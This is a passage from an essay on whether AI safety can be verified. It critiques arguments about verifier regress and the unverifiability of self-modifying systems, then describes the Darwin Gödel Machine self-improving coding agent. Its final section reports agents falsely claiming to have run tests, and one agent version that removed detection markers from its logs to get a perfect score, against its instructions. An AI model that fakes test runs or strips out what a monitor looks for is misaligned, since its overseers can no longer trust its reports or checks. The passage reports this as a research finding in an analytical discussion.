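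### Who verifies the verifier?

Even if the logic is sound, the program that applies it may have bugs. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) proposed studying verifiers as mathematical objects and sorted them into types, including individual mathematicians, the mathematical community, software, superintelligent systems, and imaginary oracles that can solve the halting problem. Any real verifier can make mistakes, so it needs another verifier to check it, and so on without end. In practice, the chain usually stops at a person, whose mind nobody can verify.

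Having a program verify itself doesn't end the regress. If a bug makes it accept every proof, it will accept a faulty proof that it has no bugs.

Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can be 100% certain that a proof or program is correct, but that people can get as much assurance as they want short of that by putting more resources into checking. The first claim is right, but the second holds only if the extra checks fail in different ways, since running the same faulty checker ten times adds nothing. He also concludes that AI is unverifiable because an AI can itself act as a verifier. If "unverifiable" means that absolute certainty is impossible, a pocket calculator is unverifiable too, so this conclusion gives no particular reason to distrust AI.

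The size of the verifier matters much more. Yampolskiy cites estimates of between 2.3 and 50 bugs per thousand lines of code. At those rates, a 300-line proof checker would initially have between one and fifteen bugs, and a million-line program between 2,300 and 50,000. People can hope to find all the bugs in the proof checker. The regress is therefore manageable when each verifier is simpler than the one it checks and the last is short enough for people to read. But in a chain of AI generations, each new verifier is more complicated than the one before, so people who rely on the latest also have to rely on all the earlier approvals.

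### Does certified safety survive a change?

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, by Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita, argues that chains of this kind can never provide lasting safety. Gumbau considers rules that turn any program into its next version, and proves that for many such rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the change preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The result follows from Rice's theorem because preserving that status is a property of a program's behaviour.

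The theorem is correct, but Gumbau concludes from it that even if people know a program is safe now, no algorithm can determine whether the next version will be. His own example shows that this doesn't follow. He counts a program as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and his rule turns each program into one that answers no input except possibly 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, and an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" for the next version is never wrong. The only thing the algorithm can't decide is whether an arbitrary program was safe in the first place.

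The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose each program in a large collection is safe because half of its code is switched off, and the next version switches that half on. People know all the programs are safe now, but to decide which will stay safe, an algorithm would have to predict what arbitrary code does.

Nobody has to permit such changes, however. Gumbau accepts that his theorem doesn't apply if people restrict the modifications a system may make, but says that such restrictions sacrifice some self-improvement. The loss can be small. The AI that controlled the dam could rewrite its planning software every day as long as it couldn't alter the gatekeeper, because the limit on the water level didn't depend on how the AI made its plans.

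Gumbau also argues that one AI can't solve the problem by supervising another. He says any supervisor able to audit a general AI must also be a general AI, so it too needs a supervisor. The argument assumes that a weaker supervisor sees how the system behaves on only some of its possible inputs, so the system can behave well on those and badly on another. This assumption fairly describes testing, and a weak judge that reads sample answers.

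The claim that an adequate supervisor has to be as general as the system it supervises doesn't fit a proof checker, because a proof about a program's code can cover every possible input, and the kernel that checks the proof is nothing like a general AI. Gumbau's paper even lists proof-carrying code among the practical methods of containment, with a verifier that stays fast and refuses some safe actions, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

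Gumbau also accepts that people can certify one fixed, finite system, in principle by searching all its possible behaviour. This would be enough for a chain if no version could run without its own certificate, because every version that ever ran would then have passed. Gumbau objects that a series of separate certificates never becomes a permanent one, but under this rule a permanent one is unnecessary. Waiting for each certificate is a real disadvantage, especially for a developer in a race with others. A greater difficulty is that nobody can yet produce a useful certificate for even one version of a large language model.

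### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Developers of self-improving AI therefore rely on tests today. In 2025, Zhang, Hu and colleagues described the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but drops the requirement to prove that each change is beneficial. They argued that such a proof is impossible in practice for most changes.

The program is a coding agent, a language model with software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. At each step, the system picks an agent from an archive, has it change its own code, and tests the new version on programming tasks. Versions that can still edit code go into the archive, including some that score worse than their parents. The best agent's ancestors included some of these lower-scoring versions, which the system would have discarded if it had kept only immediate improvements.

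After 80 steps, the best score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test that uses real faults in open-source software. It rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a procedure that generated several solutions and chose between them. The language model's weights stayed the same, so the system improved only the code around the model.

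The SWE-bench tests used up to 200 tasks. Picking the highest-scoring of many agents slightly overstates its ability, but not by enough to explain a rise of 30 percentage points. A test of this size would be very weak evidence of safety, because it would probably miss rare failures.

Some agents had claimed to run tests on their code when they hadn't, so the researchers asked the system to reduce such false claims. They measured these with a detection program that looked for markers in the agent's logs. One version of the agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although its instructions told it not to change them. The researchers discovered this because they could read the code and its history. A formal proof wouldn't have helped if the specification had required only that the detection program find no false claims, because the cheating version met that requirement.
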